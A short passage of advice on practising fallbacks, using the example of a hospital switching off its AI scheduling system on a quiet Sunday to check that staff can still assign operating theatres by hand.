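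A fallback that nobody has practised may not work. A hospital could test its fallback by switching off its AI scheduling system for two hours on a quiet Sunday. If no one on the staff can assign the operating theatres without it, the hospital can train someone. Staff who first discover the problem during an attack will probably leave the AI running.
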